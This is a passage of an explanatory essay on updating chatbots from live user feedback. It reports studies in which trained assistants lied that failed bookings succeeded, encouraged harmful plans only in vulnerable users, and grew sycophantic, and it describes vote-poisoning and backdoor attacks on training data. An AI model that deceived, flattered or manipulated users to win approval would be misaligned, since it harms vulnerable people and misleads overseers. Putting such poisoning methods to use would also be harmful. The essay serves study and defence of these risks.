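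P[Love] had two other faults that a developer might not notice from the chatbot's style. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the chatbot for correctly refusing a dangerous request, because few people react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped. Meta relied on the separate safety reward instead, but the rate of unsafe answers still rose by more than a percentage point.

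Meta's experiment is the best public evidence from real users that training on their reactions changes a chatbot as intended. It does not show that users were better off, because the A/B test counted heart reactions.

### Harming the few users who reward it

A higher average can also hide serious harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users before either company's results appeared. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In each round, the current version talked to simulated users, whose reactions came from another language model, and the researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The four settings were therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political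 questions.

In the booking setting, the tool for buying tickets failed, but the user could not see this. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence and rewarded the assistant for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds.

Williams and colleagues then tested a more realistic version of the therapy setting, in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when the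 notes contained clues other than the word "gullible".

To see why, take a simplified case in which 98% of users prefer sound advice, 2% prefer harmful encouragement, and each user gives +1 for the answer they prefer and −1 for the other. Giving everyone sound advice scores an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement scores −0.96. Giving sound advice to the 98% and harmful encouragement to the 2% scores 1.00, the maximum. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see an improvement of 0.04 over giving everyone sound advice.

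The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the therapy model remained harmful even as it scored better on safety benchmarks. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. They tried several versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but none worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about tickets, but the assistant learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed most of the damage. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original on these tests.

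The researchers used language models to play these users and decided in advance what the users would reward. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The experiment cannot show how many real people are gameable or how clearly a chatbot could identify them, though assistants with memory would often have clues in the notes they keep on their users. It does show that this harm can arise without anyone intending it. Deliberate manipulation of ratings is a separate danger.

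### A follow-up with eleven models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Half of their simulated users were gameable, so they did not retest the 2% result. They measured how much more harmful a model became toward gameable users than toward the others.

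In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the advice and political settings, they exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. The therapy and advice settings are similar, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. Larger models did less harm than smaller ones only when the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit warning, but are also better at recognizing from someone's phrasing that the person wants approval.

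Safety training gave partial protection. Two models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models the same size as those two caused little or no harm there. Eshuijs and colleagues explain that on-policy training can only reinforce what a model already produces, and a safety-trained model seldom produces harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues picked the most extreme examples from a large pool, which gave rare harmful answers more influence. The follow-up weakens the claim that training on users' reactions reliably makes models harmful. It also supports the concern that ordinary tests will miss the harm when it occurs, since neither the models' behaviour before training nor most of the seven safety benchmarks predicted which models would become harmful.

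### Would a faster loop correct itself?

Cursor's engineers argue that real users expose a cheating model because they want their work done. If so, a developer that updates every few hours should find its mistakes sooner than one that updates every few months. To test this, it helps to split the developer's error into two parts:

benefit − predicted reaction = (benefit − actual reaction) + (actual reaction − predicted reaction)

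The last term is the developer's mistake about its users. P[Love] gave high scores to farewells because it had learned from conversations in which people were leaving. Constant goodbyes would presumably have annoyed people, so if Meta had collected new hearts every day, the next P[Love] would have scored farewells lower. Fresh data can correct this kind of error quickly. Cursor could also find and fix Composer's broken tool calls and excessive questions.

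The first kind of error is the difference between what users reward and what serves them. Fresh data records what users reward more accurately, but it doesn't reduce this difference. Williams and colleagues collected reactions to the latest version of the model in every round and trained on them directly, so there were no errors from a model that predicted reactions. The harm still grew from round to round, and running more rounds per week would have produced it sooner.

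The GPT-4o rollout fits both halves of this argument. OpenAI found the problem within three days of starting the rollout because it monitored early use and many people complained. But the ratings in its A/B test had been favourable. A program that updated the model automatically on those ratings could have moved it several steps further toward flattery in those three days. OpenAI stopped because its staff judged the behaviour wrong.

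Users also disagree about whether flattery is a fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes posts by people who felt that ChatGPT's feedback was worthless once they realized it would validate any position. Others valued the validation, and some used it as a substitute for therapy. A model trained on both groups' reactions might become franker with the first group and more flattering with the second, which would raise satisfaction in both.

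People don't necessarily rate flattery lower after longer experience with it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot users discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than the other two groups did. If a developer had updated its model on these ratings after every session, the updates would have favoured sycophancy throughout the three weeks. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though it spent no less time with other people. This difference is small, and the measure was exploratory.

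Evidence from a deployed assistant is consistent with this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and a separate set that users had rated, for ones that could distort a person's beliefs or values or lead the person to act against them. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In the rated set, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Because users chose whether to give ratings and the study mostly measured the potential for harm, the finding does not show how often approval and harm go together.

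Faster feedback loops therefore help reduce harms that people notice and penalize, such as broken code or tiresome questions. They worsen harms that people enjoy or never discover, unless someone checks the model in another way.

### Rating after the outcome

One way to reduce the users' own mistake is to ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the difference with two averages:

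V_now = E_{s∼b}[U(s)]

V_later = E_{s∼P}[U(s)]

Here *s* is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and U is its value to the customer. The first average uses *b*, what the customer believes after talking to the assistant, and the second uses P, an estimate made without the assistant's answer. An assistant can raise V_now by making the customer too optimistic, but it cannot raise V_later that way.

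They tested this with small Llama models that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. They scored the real value to a shopper as −1 if the product they bought lacked a required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the cheapest suitable television cost $800 and the customer paid $1,000 for another suitable one, the score was 0.8.

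Training the models on ratings given right after the conversation raised satisfaction but lowered real value, which fell below zero in the shopping test. One model falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. When the simulated customers saw what they had bought before rating the conversation, both satisfaction and real value improved, and the model truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The later ratings also gave better results in a study with human participants. However, Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes used in training. A television's resolution is easy to verify, but nobody can simulate as reliably whether advice about a marriage or a software architecture will turn out well.

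A trial that measured real outcomes could settle much of the dispute. A developer would train copies of one model for several months and assign users to them at random. One copy would learn from users' immediate reactions every few hours, and another would learn from the same kind of reactions once a month. Comparing these two would isolate the effect of update speed. A third copy would learn from outcomes, such as whether an edit was still in use and free of faults after 60 days, and a fourth would not learn from users. Independent programmers would judge samples of each copy's work blind, and the researchers would contact a random sample of users, including those who never rate anything.

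They would also have to report results for small groups separately. If 2% of users are vulnerable, only about 2,000 of each copy's 100,000 users would be in that group, and even serious harm to them would barely change the overall average.

The third copy could not learn tonight from an outcome that takes 60 days. The developer could train a second model to predict those outcomes from the first hour of use and reward the assistant based on those predictions. The developer would then have to keep checking the predictions against the actual outcomes, because the assistant would learn to exploit the second model's errors, as Meta's chatbot did with "bye".

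## What fast updates cost

Every update costs a developer money, even when it trusts the reward signal. The developer has to compute the change to the weights, keep the model from losing old skills and send the new weights to its servers. If users get different weights, it also has to run those versions side by side. When it replaces the base model, it has to repeat much of this work. Safety testing adds staff time and delay.

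### Computing the change

Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good worked example because its size is public and Cursor trained Composer 2 from its successor, Kimi K2.5. *Kimi K2* (2025) lists 1.04 trillion weights, of which the model uses about 32 billion for each token. Most of the weights belong to blocks called "experts". Nearly every layer has 384 of them and uses eight for each token. The amount of computation depends on the 32 billion active weights, while storage and transfer depend on the full trillion.

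A standard estimate of the number of operations needed for training is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active weights and D the number of tokens. When the model reads a token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backward through the network. It calculates how the error depends on each layer's input, then how it depends on each weight, and each calculation takes two more operations per weight.

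Cursor trains on billions of tokens per round. If a round uses 5 billion, the update takes 6 × 32 billion × 5 billion, or 9.6 × 10²⁰, operations. If a GPU (the kind of processor that trains these models) performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the update takes about 670 GPU-hours, or 40 minutes on a thousand GPUs.

GPU rental prices vary a lot. *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) puts an Amazon machine with eight A100 GPUs at over $30 an hour, or almost $4 per GPU. The A100 is an older chip that cannot reach the assumed speed, so a chip that can may cost more. The update would cost about $2,700 at $4 per GPU an hour, and less than $7,000 at $10.

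Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, 3,100 times as many as in this update. By the same formula, pretraining took about 2.1 million GPU-hours, or $8.3 million at $4 per GPU-hour. Repeating it every day would take 86,000 GPUs running continuously and cost $3 billion a year. Four rounds of user data would make up 0.13% of each day's training text. Frequent batch updates would therefore teach the model the same things far more cheaply than daily retraining from scratch.

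The formula leaves out some work, such as relating distant parts of a long session to each other. A published measurement gives an idea of how much. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports training GLM-5, another very large open model, with reinforcement-learning steps of under five minutes on 28 machines with H200 GPUs. Each step used 256 attempts of up to 131,000 tokens. If the machines had the usual eight GPUs, a step took up to 19 GPU-hours. If the attempts averaged half the maximum length, 5 billion tokens would take about 300 steps and up to 5,600 GPU-hours. That is eight times the estimate above, partly because the model also had to generate the attempts, but still less than 0.3% of the GPU time for pretraining Kimi K2.

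Idle GPUs can cost more than the calculation itself. A developer that reserves a thousand GPUs for a five-hour round pays for 5,000 GPU-hours but uses 670. It could lend the GPUs to other work while they are idle. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano says Cursor did the reverse, borrowing GPUs from its production servers for artificial training when few people were using them.

### Keeping old skills

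An update that teaches a model a new function name can also make it worse at something unrelated. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, with invented biographies, so that they knew exactly what the model had learned. They trained a new model on 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them, such as when they were born. Then they taught it facts about another 20,000 people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

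The model still had most of the knowledge but had mainly lost the ability to apply it to the questions. The researchers retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the first group and tested them on the other half. A copy that had lost the knowledge should have failed, but accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken in the first 150 steps and to 96% for those taken at the end of training. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a Llama model with 8 billion weights that learned eight tasks in a row. Its accuracy on some tasks fell, occasionally to zero, and then recovered during later training.

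A developer that notices the loss may therefore be able to repair it with little training. But if a coding model loses its ability to work in an uncommon programming language, a five-hour test may miss the problem, and too few users may complain for the reward to correct it.

The usual protection is *replay*, mixing old training examples with the new ones. Storing the old examples costs little. At about four bytes per token, a batch of 5 billion tokens takes up 20 gigabytes, and a year of four batches a day takes up 29 terabytes. Cho and colleagues put storage at under $25 per terabyte a month, so the whole archive would cost about $730 a month. They argue that the main expense is GPU time, because the training program has to process the old examples again.

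How fast this expense grows depends on how the developer chooses the old examples. Suppose each round includes a fixed share κ of all earlier batches. Round t then processes

D × [1 + κ(t − 1)]

tokens. With κ at 20%, the 120th round, after a month, takes about 25 times as much computing as the first. After a year, a single round takes 195,000 GPU-hours, nearly a tenth of pretraining. A developer can avoid this growth by replaying one old token for every new one, which doubles the cost of each round but keeps it constant. However, each earlier batch then contributes less than 0.1% of its tokens after a year, and rare skills may drop out of the sample.

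Replay also slows new learning. Cho and colleagues showed this with image classifiers that learned ten tasks in turn. Classifiers that kept more old examples remembered earlier tasks better but did worse on new ones. Their remedy moves the weights that seem least useful for the new task halfway back to their previous values, then averages the weights over the rest of the training run. They report that it matched or beat more elaborate methods with a quarter to a third of the computation. Plain replay often did as well as those methods too.

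Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is in large models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and broad pretraining greatly reduce it. Wider networks have more room for different tasks to change different weights. Developers also train language models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned before. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that a general model is harder to update because it has more knowledge to keep consistent, whereas a model for insurance claims has little other knowledge to lose. Baseten sells services for running specialised models, and its article relies more on analogies with brains and the division of labour than on measurements.

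The success of ordinary training is stronger evidence, but ordinary training has only a few stages, each with data that developers chose carefully. Cursor's schedule would produce more than a thousand rounds a year, trained on whatever users did. A loss of skill too small to detect in one round could become large over a thousand. Researchers could test this by training a large model on logged user data for a thousand rounds and regularly checking skills that don't appear in the data.

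### Training methods that forget less

The developer can also limit the damage by choosing a better training method. Zheng and colleagues compared methods that need no old data. When they trained all the weights on the new task, accuracy fell to 11%. Most remedies reached at most 22%. Freezing the layers nearest the input raised accuracy to 44%, which is still far below the original level.

Adapters freeze all the original weights. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, on programming and mathematics. The models were trained on about 100,000 example answers in one set of tests and about 20 billion tokens of text in another. The models trained with LoRA generally learned less of the new material and forgot less of what they had learned before.

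Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, narrows the first half of that finding. The company's researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with adapters of many sizes. On small and medium-sized sets of examples, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning if they applied it to all layers and raised the learning rate about tenfold. It fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even the smallest adapters matched full fine-tuning.

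The researchers explain this by comparing the information in the rewards with the amount an adapter can store. A reward at the end of an attempt provides roughly one bit, enough to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. They trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives about 320,000 bits. Their smallest adapter for a model with 8 billion weights had 3 million weights, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per weight.

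This reasoning suggests that adapters have enough room for users' rewards but perhaps not for their text. If sessions average 50,000 tokens, a batch of 5 billion tokens contains 100,000 sessions and, at about one bit per session, 100,000 bits of reward. The smallest adapter could hold the rewards from about 60 such batches. But a method that learns from every token, such as self-distillation, can absorb far more information. At about one bit per token, memorising the batch would take 5 billion bits, roughly 800 times the adapter's capacity. Learning only the general lessons takes much less capacity, though nobody can yet calculate how much less.

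Adapters also save computing. Since the original weights stay fixed, training can skip calculating how the error depends on each of them, which is a third of the work. The example update would take about 450 GPU-hours instead of 670. However, in some of Thinking Machines' tests, using more examples per step hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and larger adapters did not help. This could make adapters less suitable for frequent updates like Cursor's, which need large batches because their signal is noisy. But these tests trained models to imitate example answers, so they do not settle whether the problem would affect training on user reactions.

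A more selective approach changes only the weights most closely tied to the new information. Baseten describes one version, *sparse memory fine-tuning*, for models with a special layer of many memory slots. It updates only the slots that the new text activates much more than ordinary text does. A slot that responds to `load_table` could change, while one that helps with all Python code would stay the same. Baseten doubts that this can work for everything a general model learns, because networks generalise partly by reusing the same features in many contexts.

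How much a model forgets also depends on the type of training. When a model learns by imitating example answers, a token it would almost never have written produces a very large error, and training changes the weights strongly in response. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it already tends to give, so its weights usually change less. This fits the results of Dong and colleagues, whose small model kept its ability to follow unrelated instructions after on-policy training but lost some of it after imitation. On-policy training does not remove the need for replay, however. Moonshot's engineers added hand-picked older examples to Kimi K2's reinforcement learning to prevent forgetting, and report that this substantially improved the model's performance across different subjects.

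### Sending new weights to the servers

After training, the developer has to copy the weights to the machines that answer users. At one byte per weight, Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 80 seconds, while copying an adapter with 1% as many weights takes 0.8 seconds. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), and would take almost four minutes.

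A developer running many copies of the model can have every server with the new weights pass them on to another. The number of updated servers then doubles every 80 seconds, so ten doublings would update more than a thousand servers in just over 13 minutes.

Engineers can combine many fast links inside a single computing cluster. Moonshot's first system sent every weight to every training machine, and each server then took the part it needed. This was simple but wasteful. Later systems send each part directly to the processor that will use it. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) and vLLM (2026), which makes software for running language models, all report transfer times under ten seconds.

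| Source | Model | Time for the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2*, July 2025 | Kimi K2 | under 30 seconds |
| LMSYS, April 2026 | Kimi K2 | 7.2 seconds, down from 53 |
| vLLM, August 2026 | Kimi K2, at two bytes per weight | 7.5 seconds |
| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 4 seconds, down from 60 to 90 |

These times are for training clusters with expensive networks. vLLM's test used 48 machines with eight GPUs each and moved data at least as fast as 22 of the 100-gigabit links described above. LMSYS's system needs an extra 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory for each training process.

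Cursor's artificial training is a better guide to a worldwide service, because it sent weights between four clusters in different parts of the world. Dzhulgakov says in the Sequoia Capital interview that each training step produced a new one-terabyte copy of the weights every 5 to 15 minutes. Cursor sent only the differences from the previous copy, which were about a twentieth of the size. The transfer usually took less than a minute, and the servers then paused for about 30 seconds to load the new weights. Cursor uses the same technology for live updates.

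The differences are small because of rounding. The training program stores each weight in 32 bits, while many servers use a less precise 16-bit format called BF16. Near 0.6, for example, BF16 can only represent values about 0.004 apart. If training moves a weight from 0.6 to 0.600001, the server's version usually stays the same and doesn't need to be updated. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) presents PULSE, a system that uses this effect. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes another, which sends the position and new value of each changed weight and reduces communication about a hundredfold. The servers end up with exactly the same weights as if they had received the full model.

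To find which weights changed, PULSE and some similar systems keep a copy of the previous weights, which takes up another terabyte or more for a model of this size, according to *AReaL-DTE* (2026). AReaL-DTE avoids the copy by working out the old values from the training step. The reduction in data sent also depends on small training steps. Cassano says that live training takes very large steps, so a live update may change more weights than these systems usually have to send.

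Pausing a server for 30 seconds to update it every five hours takes up less than 0.2% of its time, but updating it every minute would take up half. A server also stores intermediate results for each open conversation so that it doesn't have to reread the conversation for every new token. After an update changes the model's weights, those results no longer match the model. Recomputing them for a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take about 16 GPU-seconds, which is little for a single update but a lot if it happens after every message.

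### Different weights for different users

A shared model has a further advantage in that one server can answer many people at once. To produce a token, a processor has to read the active weights from its memory. If it reads 3 trillion bytes a second, 32 billion weights at one byte each take about 11 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.16 milliseconds at the speed assumed above. The processor can therefore read the weights once and use them for tokens in about 67 conversations in nearly the same time as for one. (A model such as Kimi K2 needs larger groups to save this much, because different conversations use different experts.)

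If every user had their own full set of weights, the server would have to read a different set for each conversation, and this saving would disappear. A one-terabyte model also needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, so every active user would tie up about $52 of computing per hour. People returning after a break might wait 80 seconds while their weights loaded. Separate full models could still make sense when a large group of agents works on one problem for one customer, since the agents could share that customer's weights and the server could process their requests together.

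Adapters keep most of the saving. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, scaled by a constant γ. For an input x, the layer's output is

W′x = Wx + γB(Ax)

The server can compute Wx for all users together and then add each user's small correction. Thinking Machines Lab notes that widely used serving software already does this. The width of A and B, called the *rank*, determines the adapter's size. A typical expert matrix in Kimi K2 is 7,168 by 2,048, or 14.7 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together have about 147,000 weights, 1% of that number.

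The saving is incomplete because the processor still has to read each user's adapter. For 67 users with 1% adapters, it would read 67% more data than without them, so it would produce about 40 times as many tokens as it could for one person, instead of 67 times. With rank-1 adapters, the loss would be a few percent.

Storing anything smaller than a full model is cheap. The costs below assume Cho and colleagues' price of $25 per terabyte a month and one byte per weight, or two bytes in the last row.

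| What each user has | Size | Monthly storage for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of a trillion-weight model | 1 TB | $25 million |
| Rank-16 adapter for that model | 10 GB | $250,000 |
| Rank-1 adapter for that model | 0.6 GB | about $16,000 |
| Rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights | 6 MB | $150 |

The computing for each user is affordable too. Suppose a programmer and a coding agent produce 200,000 tokens of conversation a day. Training an adapter once on those tokens would take about 64 GPU-seconds, or 7 cents. In practice it would cost more unless the developer trained many users' adapters together, because very small training batches waste processor time, just as answering one user at a time does.

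Thinking Machines' results show that a small adapter can store what a model learns from rewards, but one programmer still produces too few rewards for Cursor's method. A personal adapter would be more useful with a method that learns from the text of the user's corrections.

### Starting again with a new base model

An adapter corrects one particular set of weights. If the developer replaces the base model, the new W may have different dimensions, in which case the old B and A won't fit. Even if they fit, they will adjust weights that now do something else. A developer that trains the full model has the same problem, since months of updates exist only in the old model. Cursor faced this when it moved to Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2, and Cassano hoped to build later versions on Cursor's own base.

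A developer can afford to repeat the computation for a shared model. Three months of updates, at four a day, take 240,000 GPU-hours, which is about 12% of pretraining and costs just under $1 million. However, the stored reactions are to the old model's answers, so they are not on-policy for the new model, and the developer would have to deploy it to collect fresh ones. The developer could instead train the new model to imitate the old one's answers, but that could pass on the old model's errors and limit what the stronger base could do.

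Retraining personal adapters on the same three months of conversations would cost about $6.40 per user, or $6.4 million for a million users. Anthropic moved its training cutoffs three times in the first half of 2026. If each move meant a new base model, a personal adapter might last only a few months. The developer would also need to have kept the conversations, which its retention rules may not allow. Notes stored as text avoid the cost of retraining.

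### What limits each speed

If a new version has a new base model, pretraining is the largest computing cost in the release cycle. A developer with 20,000 GPUs could repeat Kimi K2's pretraining in a little over four days, though the leading companies presumably train larger models on more data. User data adds little to this cost. Money therefore limits how often a developer can train a new base, but not how often it can update an existing one.

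For batches every five hours, computing and transfer are manageable. With a thousand GPUs, training takes 40 minutes and transfer takes a few more. Extra GPUs would shorten the training, but users would still need time to produce billions of tokens and react to the results. Over many rounds, the work most likely to grow is preserving old skills, through either more replay or broader tests to find what the model has lost.

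Transfer time would prevent a shared model from updating after every interaction. Computing an update from one exchange of 5,000 tokens takes only 2.4 GPU-seconds. But if users had a million exchanges a day, about 930 would arrive during an 80-second transfer, and about 80 even during a seven-second one. The developer would have to combine them, so the model would learn in very small batches.

Personal adapters avoid this limit because a user's changes have to reach only the server that answers that user. GPU memory then becomes the limit. If 100,000 people used the model at the same time, their 10-gigabyte adapters would fill 12,500 GPUs that held nothing else. Rank-1 adapters for the same model would fit on about 800.

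## Who can corrupt the updates or extract data from them

If a developer updates a shared model every five hours, hostile users get a new chance to influence it each time. They could plant false claims or insecure habits in the data. The model could also learn one customer's private information and repeat it to another. Intruders in the training or delivery systems could steal or change the weights. Faults in one version's answers could also end up in the data that trains the next.

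### Tay and BlenderBot

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot, and it expected Tay to improve by talking to more people. Within 24 hours, a coordinated group of users had exploited a weakness in Tay to make it post abuse. Microsoft took it offline.

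Microsoft's chatbot Tay probably did not learn hatred from its users, though people often describe it that way. According to Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016), a weakness allowed users to make Tay repeat vile statements. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) lists "learning" among the inappropriate terms used to describe Tay. The episode shows that hostile users may arrive on the first day and work together, but it is little evidence of whether they can change a model's weights.

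Six years later, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied how a model could learn from the public while ignoring hostile users. Crowdworkers judged that 31% of the messages people sent to BlenderBot were of poor quality, and that 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, were rude or inappropriate.

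For their main experiment, Ju and colleagues invented users, gave each about ten messages that people had already labelled as safe or unsafe, and trained a small classifier on 200 of the messages. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

| Training data | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% |
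| Half trolls, no filter | 31% |
| Half trolls, filter judges each message separately | 19% |
| Half trolls, filter judges users as well as messages | 12% |
| Half trolls, all troll examples correctly removed | 8% |

The filters compare each label with the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data. The best one drops users who disagree with the predictions too often, then drops individual suspicious messages from everyone else. A gentler version gives each message x a score:

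score(x) = αf(x) + (1 − α)g(x)

Here f is the agreement between the label and the prediction, g is the average agreement for the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.5, a doubtful message with an f of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other messages average 0.9, but only 0.4 if they average 0.2. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot, this version found trolls better than a filter that scored each message separately.

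The filters failed against trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked all of them safe. Without a filter the error rate was 21%, and the filter that had worked best raised it to 28%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind for comparison. A competent attacker would probably behave more like these trolls than like people who mislabel at random. Ju and colleagues did not establish whether repeated learning from users would increase the model's errors or correct them.

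### Changing a shared model with votes

A chatbot's users normally can't write its training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this restriction protects the model. The attacker is one ordinary user who can send prompts and vote on the answers, but has no access to the training system. The user gets the model to state a falsehood and then votes for that answer.

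The researchers simulated the records of such a user and mixed them with ordinary feedback. In the main tests, 200 of 2,000 training examples were hostile, and the model was Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. They then asked it related questions without the attacker's wording. Each question offered a true and a false answer, or a secure and an insecure piece of code:

- The model chose a false claim about an invented animal, the "wag", 5% of the time before training. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts.
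- For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.
- For code that skips a standard security check, the rate rose to 53%.

Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an evaluation gate that used only such tests would have let the altered model through.

The rise from 5% to 51% is large, but guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the model may have become unsure about wags rather than come to believe in them. On open questions, which are a harder test, the false claims about animals and news mostly disappeared with training sets of up to 5,000 examples. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were hostile, the model produced the planted content in 16% of its answers. The insecure code, however, appeared in 60% of answers to open coding tasks with just 200 hostile examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is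 easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, coding assistants are more exposed than the wag example indicates.

The training method also mattered. The researchers report effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones with a method that learns from pairs of answers. These effects are much weaker than their main results, although the researchers call them comparable.

The experiment shows that votes can change more than a model's tone, but not that one person could do this to ChatGPT or Claude. It used small models, without a developer's filters or any other reward signal opposing the votes. Two hundred votes on one subject would also be easy to notice if they came from one account, though harder to connect if they came from 200.

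### Does the number of hostile examples matter, or their share?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large pretraining set dilutes an attack, as developers had some reason to think. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a *backdoor*.

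Planting 250 documents was enough to make the attack work at every model size, but planting 100 was not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text. The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

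The risk to fast updates depends heavily on whether an attack needs a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data. The example batch of 5 billion tokens contains 100,000 sessions, and three months of such batches, at four a day, contain 36 million. If an attack needed 1% of the data, a single batch would be a far easier target than a quarterly release, because the attacker would have to supply 1,000 sessions instead of 360,000.

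If the attack needs 250 sessions regardless of the total, the attacker has to do the same work in both cases, but hostile sessions are easier to find in the small batch because they make up a larger share of it. A reviewer who read 1,000 random sessions would see 2.5 hostile ones on average in the batch, but would probably see none in the quarterly data. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of hostile examples also mattered most in their feedback experiment. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the false-news attack still succeeded 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

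An attacker could also spread the sessions over many rounds to avoid attention. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more hostile examples when they packed many into the same training step. They suspect that success depends on the number of successive steps with hostile data, which would favour a slow attack. But they also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, which would make a slow attack harder. They did not test which effect would be stronger over hundreds of live rounds.

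### Why pretraining results may not apply to feedback

An attacker who targets pretraining writes text for the model to imitate, but that text must first get into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tracks content that outsiders plant on other people's web pages through crawling, text extraction and filtering to see whether it does. User feedback reaches the developer directly and can enter training the same day, so an attacker learns much sooner whether an attempt has worked.

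But a vote carries far less information than a document, and users can't vote for behaviour the model never produces. Developers usually combine user ratings with other rewards and penalise large departures from an earlier version, which may cancel out a small group's votes. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis finding that misleading a model through stored preference data may take many hostile comparisons. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hillel and colleagues, since changing one narrow claim may take much less data than redirecting a model's general behaviour.

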